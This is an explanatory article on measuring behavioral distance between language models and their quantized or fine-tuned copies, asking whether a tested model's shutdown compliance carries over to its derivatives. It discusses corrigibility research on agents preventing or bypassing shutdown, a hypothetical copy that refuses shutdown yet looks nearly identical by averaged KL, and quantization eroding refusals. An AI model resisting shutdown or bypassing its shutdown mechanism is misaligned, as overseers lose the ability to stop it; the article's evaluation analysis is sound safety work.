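# Measuring behavioral distance between a language model and its derivatives

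## Copies of a model, distances between them, and the shutdown question

Behavioral distance measures how differently two language models respond to the same inputs. It is mostly of interest for copies, because few people run a language model exactly as its developer trained it. They compress it to fit a cheaper machine, train it further on their own data, use its answers to train a smaller model, or rent it from a company that runs it on its own software. Each change shifts the outputs, sometimes imperceptibly, and whoever tested the original has to decide how far the test results still apply to the copy. The result considered here is that the model shuts down when an authorized person tells it to.

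A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

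$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model operates other software by producing tokens, just as it does when it writes text. A command to stop a process, for example, is a string of tokens. Next-token distributions are therefore a reasonable starting point even when the behavior of interest is an action.

The original is the reference model, and anything made from it is a derivative. Quantization makes a derivative by storing the weights (the numbers learned in training) or the intermediate values with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. This saves memory but introduces rounding errors. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually has fewer weights, and they need not resemble the teacher's. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights and continues training on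 new data, often to change behavior, so some distance is intended. A company that serves someone else's model may also alter the outputs without changing the weights, through its hardware, its numerical precision or the hidden instructions it adds to each prompt.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical outputs. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares a model with itself, where one run reuses stored intermediate results and the other recomputes everything. Differences caused by changes that should not affect the output set a noise floor, and a distance below it is not evidence that a copy differs from its original.

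### Measuring the difference

If two models each write their own reply, one differing token near the start can make the rest of the replies diverge. Comparing the models' predictions at the fiftieth token then means comparing predictions about two different texts. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding both models the same fixed text and comparing their predictions at every position, where both have seen the same preceding words. In a typical test, *Shifter Quantization* (2026) compares predictions at 147,900 positions from 580 passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with the original 16-bit model as the reference. The method does not measure how small differences compound once a model writes freely.

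Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, averages three quantities over the $T$ positions of such a text. With $p_t$ for the reference model's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the derivative's, they are:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac1T\sum_t \mathbf 1\left[\arg\max p_t\neq\arg\max q_t\right]$$

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1T\sum_t\frac12\sum_v\left|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\right|$$

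$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The token flip rate is the share of positions at which the two models rank different tokens first, and top-token agreement is one minus that share. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, measured in nats, and has no upper limit.

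A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to compute all of them. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on", and compare a reference model with two derivatives:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Friday | Top token | TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Monday | – | – |
| Derivative A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Tuesday | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Derivative B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Monday | 0.15 | 0.057 |

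For derivative A, TV is half of 0.10 + 0 + 0.10, which is 0.10. KL is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.40) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.45) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15), or 0.112 + 0 − 0.055 = 0.057. Derivative B has exactly the same KL and moves more probability overall, yet it keeps the top token, while A changes it. At a single position, then, neither KL nor TV determines whether the top token changes. Both distances are related to top-token changes only as a tendency over many positions.

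The order of the two models matters in KL. Swapping them changes derivative A's KL from 0.057 to 0.076 nats. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, weights each log-ratio by the reference model's probabilities, so it is large when the derivative drops something that the reference model does and much smaller when the derivative adds something new. If the reference model gives some continuation a one-in-a-million chance and the derivative gives it one in ten, the forward KL is about 0.105 nats, and it would stay about the same if the reference model's chance were one in a billion. The reverse KL is 1.06 nats and keeps growing as the continuation becomes rarer in the reference model. The usual forward KL is therefore less sensitive to a copy picking up a behavior its original never showed.

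Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, put the reference model first in the KL divergence. Felicio does the same to study how compression disturbs the original model's own decisions. Work on reinforcement learning often reverses the order. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), the model in training comes first, and the average runs over text that it generates. A KL from a training log and a KL from a compression report are therefore different quantities, even for the same pair of models.

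Per-token KLs add up over a reply. Because the probability of a reply is a product, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it is a sum, with one term per token. Averaging over the replies that $p$ writes gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) works through the algebra line by line, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gets the same sum by iterating the chain rule for KL, a textbook identity. A pair of models at 0.01 nats per token is thus 5 nats apart over a 500-token reply, which corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of the model that wrote it. TV cannot build up in this way,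 since it stops at 1. The equality also needs prefixes that come from the first model. On a fixed Wikipedia passage, the sum of the per-token KLs does not equal the distance between the replies that the models would write.

Nobody can compute the sequence-level figure exactly, because it involves every possible string. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) deals with estimating it from samples, and describes the usual practice for models that answer prompts, which is to report an average over a corpus of prompts. With $D(x)$ for the frequency of prompt $x$ in that corpus, the reported number is

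$$\sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The input distribution $D$ is part of the measurement. Replace Wikipedia passages with medical questions and the distance changes, although neither model has.

Very small distances are also prone to numerical error. KL can never be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* reports that the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, returned negative values in 16-bit arithmetic. This happened at 30.2% of tokens for one nearly lossless 8-bit copy and 12.3% for another. The function also understated the average KL by 19.0% and 4.4%, respectively. These errors matter because people use small differences in KL to choose between close copies.

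### Distance from the original and quality of the copy

None of these numbers measures how good a model is. Accuracy compares a model's answers with an answer key. Perplexity compares its predictions with real text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_t\ln q_t(y_t)\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the token that actually comes next, so a lower value means better prediction. The reference model appears in neither measure. Perplexity is in a sense a distance too, but from the data: as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) sets out, training on text amounts to minimizing the KL from the distribution of that text to the model. Two towns can each lie a hundred kilometers from a third and still be far from each other, and two models can have equal perplexity and disagree often.

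Accuracy hides disagreement in a similar way. Suppose a copy answers 1,000 test questions, gets 40 right that the reference model got wrong, and gets 40 wrong that the reference model got right. Its accuracy has not moved, but 8% of its answers have changed between right and wrong. These are answer flips. Nikolić and colleagues write the relation as an identity,

$$\text{score}_{q}=\text{score}_{p}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

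with $V$ the number of flips, $f$ the share of them that are improvements and $N$ the number of questions. When improvements and losses balance, $f$ is one half and the second term vanishes, however many flips there are.

Two copies at the same distance from the original can differ widely in accuracy, depending on the direction of their flips. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, in two different ways (pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero). On grade-school math problems, both copies were 0.10 nats from the original and had nearly the same token flip rate, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

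*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that perturbed six models by increasing amounts and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, math, code and retrieval. All six kept their baseline accuracy on these tests as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. But a benchmark score pools many questions, so a copy could fail a few particular ones without anyone noticing. A copy's response to shutdown is more like its answer to one of those questions than like its pooled score.

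### What a shutdown guarantee asks

A shutdown guarantee, as the term is used here, is an assurance, proved or tested, that a system stops when an authorized person tells it to and does not prevent such requests. The idea comes from a broader one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They set at least four conditions:

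1. The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or switch it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They then take shutdown as a small, formal test case and ask what utility function (the score an agent acts to maximize) would produce the right behavior. The function should give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. It should favor building subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates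 the clause on subagents and successors under the name "corrigible progeny".

The requirements conflict. If shutting down earns the agent less than continuing, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if shutting down earns more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues prove both results in a simple three-step model. One proposed remedy compensates the agent for shutting down with whatever it would have earned by continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a naive version of this remedy is fragile. The agent accepts shutdown when bypassing the button would earn it slightly less, but bypasses the button for a trivial gain. Carey points out that the bypass can also represent the agent removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so the same design fails to pass shutdown behavior on to subagents. Language models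 do not maximize an explicit score of this kind, so the example applies to them only as a warning. Still, a guarantee that depends on such a fine balance is unlikely to survive small changes to a model.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets a weaker requirement than corrigibility. An agent is shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. The engineering problem is to build agents that respond to a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause its use, and are otherwise competent. Corrigibility, Thornley notes, also requires the agent to repair the button, let people modify its architecture, and preserve all these behaviors as it creates subagents and changes itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a shutdown request in any form, limits the duty to comply to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on encouraging one's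 own shutdown. This version suits language models best because people usually address them in text and their replies depend heavily on context.

The clause on successors covers only copies that the system itself makes, such as a student that an agent trains to take over its work. If an engineer quantizes the agent and the result ignores shutdown requests, the original has violated nothing, and a proof about the original's incentives doesn't apply to the copy. Assurance about that copy has to come from a new test or from evidence that it behaves like the original in the situations that matter.

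Nayebi describes one kind of closeness that would be enough for a designed agent that learns its objective imperfectly. In the single-step case, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times an error term that includes the largest error in the learned objective over all possible histories. An average error would not be enough for that proof, because it can be small even when the error on one history is large.

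### Why people want to carry a result over

Most people who make or use copies of a model can't test every copy from scratch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzes 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and maps family trees in which fine-tuned and quantized models descend from a common parent, some over many generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin. Nikolić and colleagues note that the community has published hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that running a full set of benchmarks on each is so expensive that people turn to cheaper distances such as KL.

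The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also lets a company reduce its evaluation work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model" whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and there are no known differences, such as in propensities or safety measures, that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation. This saves considerable time, since the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

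The same code lists loss of control among its risks, which includes losing the ability to shut a model down. The benchmark condition is of little help with that risk because it treats a lower score as a sign of safety. That is sensible for a model's ability to write malicious software, but it has no clear connection to whether the model obeys a shutdown request. The condition on propensities is more relevant, but it covers only known differences, and a company that has never tested the copy with a shutdown request won't know whether it responds differently from the original.

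### One prompt in a million

Suppose that shutdown requests make up one prompt in a million, and that the first token of the reply decides whether the model complies. The reference model complies with probability 0.999 and the derivative with probability 0.001. The two models have identical distributions on every other prompt. Each prompt contributes one scored token.

On the shutdown requests, the distance is about as large as one could fear:

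$$0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.001}+0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.999}=0.998\ln 999\approx 6.9\text{ nats}$$

TV on these prompts is 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. Averaged over all prompts, however, the KL is 6.9 divided by a million, or about 0.0000069 nats, which is about 16,000 times smaller than the median of 0.108 nats that Felicio reports for 4-bit copies. Top-token agreement falls from 1 to 0.999999. An evaluator who drew 147,900 prompts at random, the number of positions in the Wikipedia test described earlier, would have about a 14% chance of drawing at least one shutdown request.

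An ordinary 4-bit copy complies with shutdown requests exactly as often as the original, but its average KL from the original is 0.108 nats because rounding changes its predictions slightly everywhere. By this measure, the derivative that refuses to shut down is 16,000 times closer to the original than the 4-bit copy is. When KL is averaged over shutdown requests alone, the refusing derivative is 6.9 nats away and the 4-bit copy is near zero.

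## Quantized copies that score the same and answer differently

The usual way to check that quantization hasn't changed a model's behavior is to compare the benchmark scores of the original and the copy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) also compared their individual answers. The study tested chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families on seven standard benchmarks, before and after compression with six quantization schemes. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only the scheme that stores weights in 8 bits and keeps intermediate values at 16 bits produced hardly any flips.

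These figures leave out questions where the two models gave different wrong answers. Including them would make the counts 19% higher on one benchmark and 43% higher on another. Flips were rarer on easy questions. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Larger models also flipped less, though Llama 2 70B still flipped 3–8% of its answers at 4 bits. Flips were most common where the models had to write out several steps of reasoning. On grade-school math problems, 12–30% of results flipped at 8 and 4 bits.

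### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Quantization corrects about as many answers as it spoils. This is surprising because a decent model has more right answers than wrong ones, and randomly changing a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Rounding errors shift every probability a little, and a small shift changes the answer only if the top two options are close. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama 2 70B was 0.758 on the questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

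Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, the copy gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the other 400. If a third of those 53 new answers are correct, the copy gains 18 right answers, and if half are, it gains 26. The share is usually above a third because the remaining options are not equally likely. The score falls by 0.4 to 1.2 points, while about 5% of the answers switch between right and wrong.

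Changed answers can cancel out in the total score, but each answer has its own margin over the alternatives, which an evaluator can measure on the original model before making any copy. If the original complies with a shutdown request by only a narrow margin, that reply is among the most likely to change under quantization.

Perplexity can stay constant for a similar reason. If a model gives two successive words of a text probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, its perplexity on them is 5. A copy that gives them 0.20 and 0.20 has the same perplexity, because one log-probability fell by ln 2 and the other rose by ln 2, leaving their average unchanged. Dutta and colleagues plotted these differences in log-probability for four quantization schemes on Wikipedia text. The copies' log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added, and such noise leaves perplexity unchanged however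 large it is. They consider this a good analogy for what compression does but are not sure it is accurate.

### What llama.cpp measures

Many published figures on quantized copies come from llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Its measuring tool, documented in *Perplexity*, first runs the original model over a text, by convention the test portion of the Wikipedia collection WikiText-2. It saves the model's scores for every possible next token at every position, which take up 37 GiB for Llama 3. It then runs the copy over the same text and compares the two sets of scores.

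The tool reports the mean KL with the original first, top-token agreement (under the name "same top p"), the ratio of the two perplexities, and the change in the probability of the token that actually comes next. Its results for two models from Meta are:

| Format | Nominal bits | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | Llama 3 8B: KL (nats) | Llama 3 8B: top-token agreement | Llama 2 7B: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
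| q8_0 | 8 | 6.234 | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 0.0004 |
| q6_K | 6 | 6.253 | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 0.0021 |
| q4_K_M | 4 | 6.407 | 0.031 | 91.9% | 0.013 |
| q2_K | 2 | 9.752 | 0.445 | 71.1% | 0.109 |

The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B has a perplexity only 0.04% above the original's, but it ranks a different token first at 2.3% of positions. At 4 bits, the perplexity is 2.8% higher and the top token differs at about one position in twelve.

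The spread of the changes helps to separate noise from worse prediction. At 8 bits, the largest 1% of drops in the probability of the correct next token start at 3.7 percentage points and the largest 1% of rises at 3.5, which is nearly symmetric. At 4 bits the figures are 19.6 and 12.1, so this copy is both noisier and worse at predicting text. The 4-bit copy is an ordinary one, with a mean KL of 0.031 nats, but at one position in a thousand the probability of the correct token falls by at least 56 points, and at the worst position it falls by 98.7, from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

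To estimate the noise floor, llama.cpp compares Llama 3 8B with itself in two 16-bit number formats. The KL is 0.000025 nats and the top tokens agree at 99.74% of positions, so the 8-bit copy is clearly further from the original than this. But the tool also rounds the original's scores when it saves them, and this step alone produces a KL of 0.00055, about 40% of the figure for the 8-bit copy. In the 16-bit models that Felicio tested, the original's two leading tokens had exactly the same score at a median of 1.16% of positions, and a change of top token there means very little. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* reports that computed KLs are least reliable for the copies closest to the original. With 16-bit arithmetic and PyTorch's default averaging, the computed KL to an 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58% of its true value, depending on how many rows the software processed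 at once.

The number of bits is only a rough guide to the distance. The same 4-bit format moves Llama 3 8B two and a half times as far from its original as it moves Llama 2 7B. For plain rounding, Felicio finds a median distance of 0.0009 nats at 8 bits, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits, though some 4-bit copies reach 0.75. Plain rounding to 2 bits destroys a model, with KL reaching 8 to 18 nats and 94–100% of the top tokens changing, whereas llama.cpp's more elaborate 2-bit format leaves 71% of them unchanged. A blog post, *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026), gives typical values of 0.001–0.005 nats for a well-made 6-bit copy and 0.01–0.05 for 4 bits, for models similar to Alibaba's Qwen. It recommends using these ranges to rank copies, not to judge their quality.

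### From distance to changed tokens

A reader who sees "KL 0.03" in a report may want to know how many of the model's choices have changed. Dutta and colleagues found that KL and answer flips rank copies in nearly the same order on MMLU (rank correlation 0.981), but that ranking can't be used to convert a KL value into a number of flips. Felicio worked out the conversion for token flips, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several methods of quantization and pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Most of the texts were the original model's answers to math problems, exam questions or Wikipedia prompts, which every copy then processed under teacher forcing. One other set was real Wikipedia text.

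TV was close to the token flip rate. The flip rate divided by TV had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a copy with a TV of 0.05 changes about 5% of the top tokens. The flip rate scales with the square root of KL, so a copy with four times the KL changes about twice as many tokens.

The square root follows from how the two quantities respond to a small disturbance. A model gives each token $v$ a raw score $z(v)$, its logit, and makes the token's probability proportional to $e^{z(v)}$. Let compression change each score by a small amount $\Delta(v)$. The copy's distribution is then

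$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{\Delta(v)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\Delta(u)}}$$

Putting this into the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\Delta(u)}-\sum_v p(v)\,\Delta(v)$$

For small changes, the logarithm on the left is approximately the mean of $\Delta$ under $p$ plus half its variance. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

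Doubling every change in the scores therefore quadruples KL.

The top token depends on the gap $g$ between the two highest scores. Compression moves this gap by $\Delta g$, the difference between the changes in those two scores, and the order reverses if the gap shrinks by more than $g$. Doubling the changes in the scores only doubles $\Delta g$. Now suppose that small gaps occur with density $\rho$, so that a share $\rho h$ of positions has a gap below some small $h$. A share $\rho|\Delta g|$ of positions is then close enough to reverse, and about half of the shifts go in the direction that reverses them. (Felicio checked this on 372 copies, and the median share was 50.4%.) Hence

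$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\,\mathbb E|\Delta g|=\frac{\rho A}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $A$ is defined by $\mathbb E|\Delta g|=A\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and measures how strongly the disturbance acts on the top two tokens in particular.

The same reasoning explains the ratio of flips to TV. If only two tokens are possible, the leader's probability is $\pi=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and a small shift in the gap changes it by $\pi(1-\pi)|\Delta g|$, which is also the TV at that position. As the gap goes from zero to infinity, $\pi$ goes from one half to one, so the integral of $\pi(1-\pi)$ over all gaps is one half. If gaps are spread evenly, the average TV is therefore $\tfrac12\rho\,\mathbb E|\Delta g|$, which equals the flip rate. In real text, large gaps are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers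 it. These two effects roughly cancel.

Felicio's results on a training method fit the rule that the flip rate grows with the square root of the KL. Some developers continue a model's training while simulating the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. For Google's Gemma 3, this cut the KL of 4-bit copies to between 0.29 and 0.57 of the usual value. The flip rate fell only to between 0.55 and 0.77 of its usual value, close to the square roots of the KL ratios, 0.54 and 0.75. A 71% reduction in KL therefore prevents less than half of the changed tokens. The relation holds up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, beyond which flips grow faster than the square root.

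#### Why the same KL means different things on different texts

The factor in front of the square root ranges from 0.130 to 0.565 across Felicio's combinations of model and text, so a KL of 0.01 nats can mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens changed. For a single model, changing only the text changes the factor by 1.6 to 2.6 times.

The same average KL can correspond to different numbers of flips on different texts, mostly because flips follow the square root of KL at each position, while reports average KL over all tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose a copy has an average KL of 0.01 nats on each of two texts. On the first, KL is 0.01 at every position, so its square root is 0.1 throughout. On the second, KL is 0.1 at one position in ten and zero elsewhere, so its square root is 0.32 at those positions and averages 0.032 over the whole text. The first text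 therefore has about three times as many flips. Solutions to math problems are more like the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for the divergence. Wikipedia articles are more like the first. TV avoids the problem because it needs no square root.

Felicio then took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller reported distance:

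| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is reliable for choosing between copies within one table. It is much less so for comparing two tables that used different texts.

The results carried over only partly to computer code. Felicio wrote down five predictions before generating a set of Python solutions with eight of the 19 models. For all eight, flips still grew roughly as the square root of KL, and the ratio of flips to TV stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, as predicted. The other three predictions, about converting KL, each failed for at least half of the models. One of these required all kinds of compression to stay within 5.5% of a common curve, and it failed for every model, with deviations of up to 43%. That limit was strict,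 and most of the earlier data would also have failed it. The deviations came largely from pruning, which spread its changes more evenly over the code than the other methods did, so KL understated its flips.

TV also failed once on code, when the ratio of flips to TV fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo, one of three new models in a second test. Still, when Felicio used a model's results on one text to predict its flips on another, the median error was 10–16% with TV, compared with 34–53% with KL. TV is less common in reports than KL, though *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to evaluate llama.cpp's formats.

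These results concern the number of changed tokens. For a single position, Felicio proves that if the top token changes, TV is at least half the probability margin between the original's first two choices. If the original complies with a shutdown request with probability 0.999 and refuses with probability 0.001, reversing that choice requires a TV of at least 0.499 at that position, which an average can hide. The conversions also assume that compression acts much like random noise. Felicio did not test distillation and warns that fine-tuned models need a separate check.

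### The amount of change and its direction

Distance might still be useful for choosing the best of several copies. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They scored each copy on benchmarks in coding, math, instruction following and tool use, and compared the scores with KL on WikiText-2. Across all copies, those with higher KL tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral.

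The badly damaged copies produced most of that correlation. The correlation was 0.00 among the 17 Qwen copies with a KL of at most 0.064 nats, and −0.24 (not statistically significant) among the 16 Devstral copies with a KL of at most 0.027 nats. Thirteen other ways of measuring distance, including top-token agreement, longer passages, the size of the largest KLs and a comparison restricted to the models' answers, did no better.

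This is circular because Nikolić and colleagues chose the two thresholds so that the correlation below them would not be significant. They therefore repeated the analysis on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, whatever their KL, and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. Each group had only 16 to 22 copies, so the analysis could have missed a modest correlation. The correlation was −0.51 on one of the Qwen benchmarks, which consisted of math problems set in pictures, with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

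Among low-KL copies, KL predicted how many benchmark answers flipped, with a correlation of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. It predicted much less about the share of flips that were improvements, and the score depends on both the number of flips and that share. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because a small deviation in a math solution can spoil every later step, whereas a programming problem has many correct solutions, so a copy can depart from the original's wording and still be right.

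KL did not identify the failures on individual prompts either. On programming problems, the KL of a copy's failed answers was only 8–22% higher than that of its successful ones. When exactly one of two copies solved a problem, the copy with the lower KL on that problem was the successful one 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a similar result for models working as coding agents. KL had not reliably predicted the success of copies of a small Qwen model, and the 8-bit and 5-bit copies of a larger one solved more tasks than the 16-bit version. The 16-bit version ran out of time far more often, which may explain part of the difference.

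These benchmarks reward correct answers, so each flip counts as a gain or a loss. A copy's refusals can change independently of its scores. For shutdown requests, the worrying change is toward refusing, and KL divergence gives little information about which way a reply moved.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, count the questions that both the original and the copy answer correctly, and name the result correctness agreement. If both models score 60%, their agreement can lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. The share of flips follows directly:

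$$\text{flips}=\text{accuracy}_p+\text{accuracy}_q-2\times\text{agreement}$$

At an agreement of 60% there are no flips, and at 20% four answers in five have flipped, with no change in the score.

Their most striking example is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a test that asks which of two nouns a sentence refers to. The original and a 6-bit copy both score 52%, but they are both correct on only 29.4% of the questions, so by the formula 45% of the answers flipped. With two options per question, 52% is close to chance, and two models guessing independently at that rate would both be correct on 27%. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often answers flip on questions where the model has a clear preference.

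Other figures suggest that Rababah and colleagues tested the originals and the copies in different ways. Their 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 8.12 on Wikipedia text, against 6.45 for the original, and an accuracy of 64.2% on science questions, against 81.1%. In llama.cpp's measurements, 8-bit storage barely changed the perplexity of the closely related Llama 3 8B. Agreement on science questions is also nearly the same at 8 bits (62.0%) and 4 bits (61.9%), although more rounding should do more damage. Rababah and colleagues also take an agreement of 68.2% to mean that 31.8% of answers flipped, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong. Their own accuracies imply that 15.4% flipped. The measured values probably overstate the effect of quantization, though the bounds on agreement are sound.

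### Where the changes fall

The changed tokens are few and unevenly spread, even within one reply. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* compares an original model with a very close copy that uses 5.7 bits per weight. The original generated short programs, and the copy predicted each next token from the original's text (teacher forcing). The copy ranked a different token first at 4 of 512 positions in one program and at 11 of 512 in another. If the copy had been generating on its own with greedy decoding, its text would have diverged from the original's at the first of these positions.

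*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that in models that reason at length before answering, KL divergence is largest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can change direction. Quantization barely affects the tokens that carry out a calculation already under way. A heavily compressed 3-bit copy wrote hesitation words such as "Wait" more often than the original. An agent deciding whether to stop or continue is also at a point where its text can branch. If quantization affects that decision as it affects branch points in math problems, an average over all the agent's tokens would understate the effect.

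Damage also varies with the kind of input. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, from the newsletter localbench, describes a test on about 250,000 tokens of coding, general chat, tool calls, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents, with inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens. The test computes KL from the 40 most probable tokens at each position of the prompt. The KL values are higher than the 0.01–0.03 nats often reported for 4-bit copies on Wikipedia text, which localbench attributes to the harder inputs.

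In localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, an 8-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B differs from the original by 0.069 nats on science questions, 0.078 on tool calls, 0.222 on non-Latin scripts and 0.466 on long documents. The difference on long documents is almost seven times the difference on science questions.

localbench, in *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache, where a model keeps intermediate values for the text it has already read. With a 4-bit cache, the two Qwen 3.6 models had overall KLs of 0.087 and 0.117 nats, which localbench considers usable. By category, KL was 0.581 on long documents, 0.086 on tool calls and near zero on everything else. If the six categories count equally and the other four contribute nothing, long documents and tool calls alone produce an average of 0.111. Someone who uses the model for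 short chats would see almost none of the change that the average reports, and someone who gives it long documents would see about five times as much.

The inputs on which a quantized copy differs most from its original depend on the model and on what the engineer rounds. Tool calls were among the least affected inputs for Gemma and the second most affected for Qwen. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 3.6 differs most from its original on inputs such as long contexts with many tool calls. A person may well tell a working agent to stop in such a context, but a standard KL report uses short Wikipedia passages, which contain nothing like it.

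## Quantized copies that keep their quality and change what they refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A quantized copy can lose some of that training without any sign of it in its benchmark scores, because Wikipedia passages, exam questions and math problems contain almost nothing that a model should refuse. Refusal is the closest well-studied behavior to obeying a shutdown request. Both are responses to prompts that are rare in ordinary use, and the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it is a refusal.

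### Good scores and fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests the common shortcut of skipping safety tests on a quantized model if its measured quality has held up. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The formats are those of llama.cpp, from 16 bits down to 2, and two 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values.

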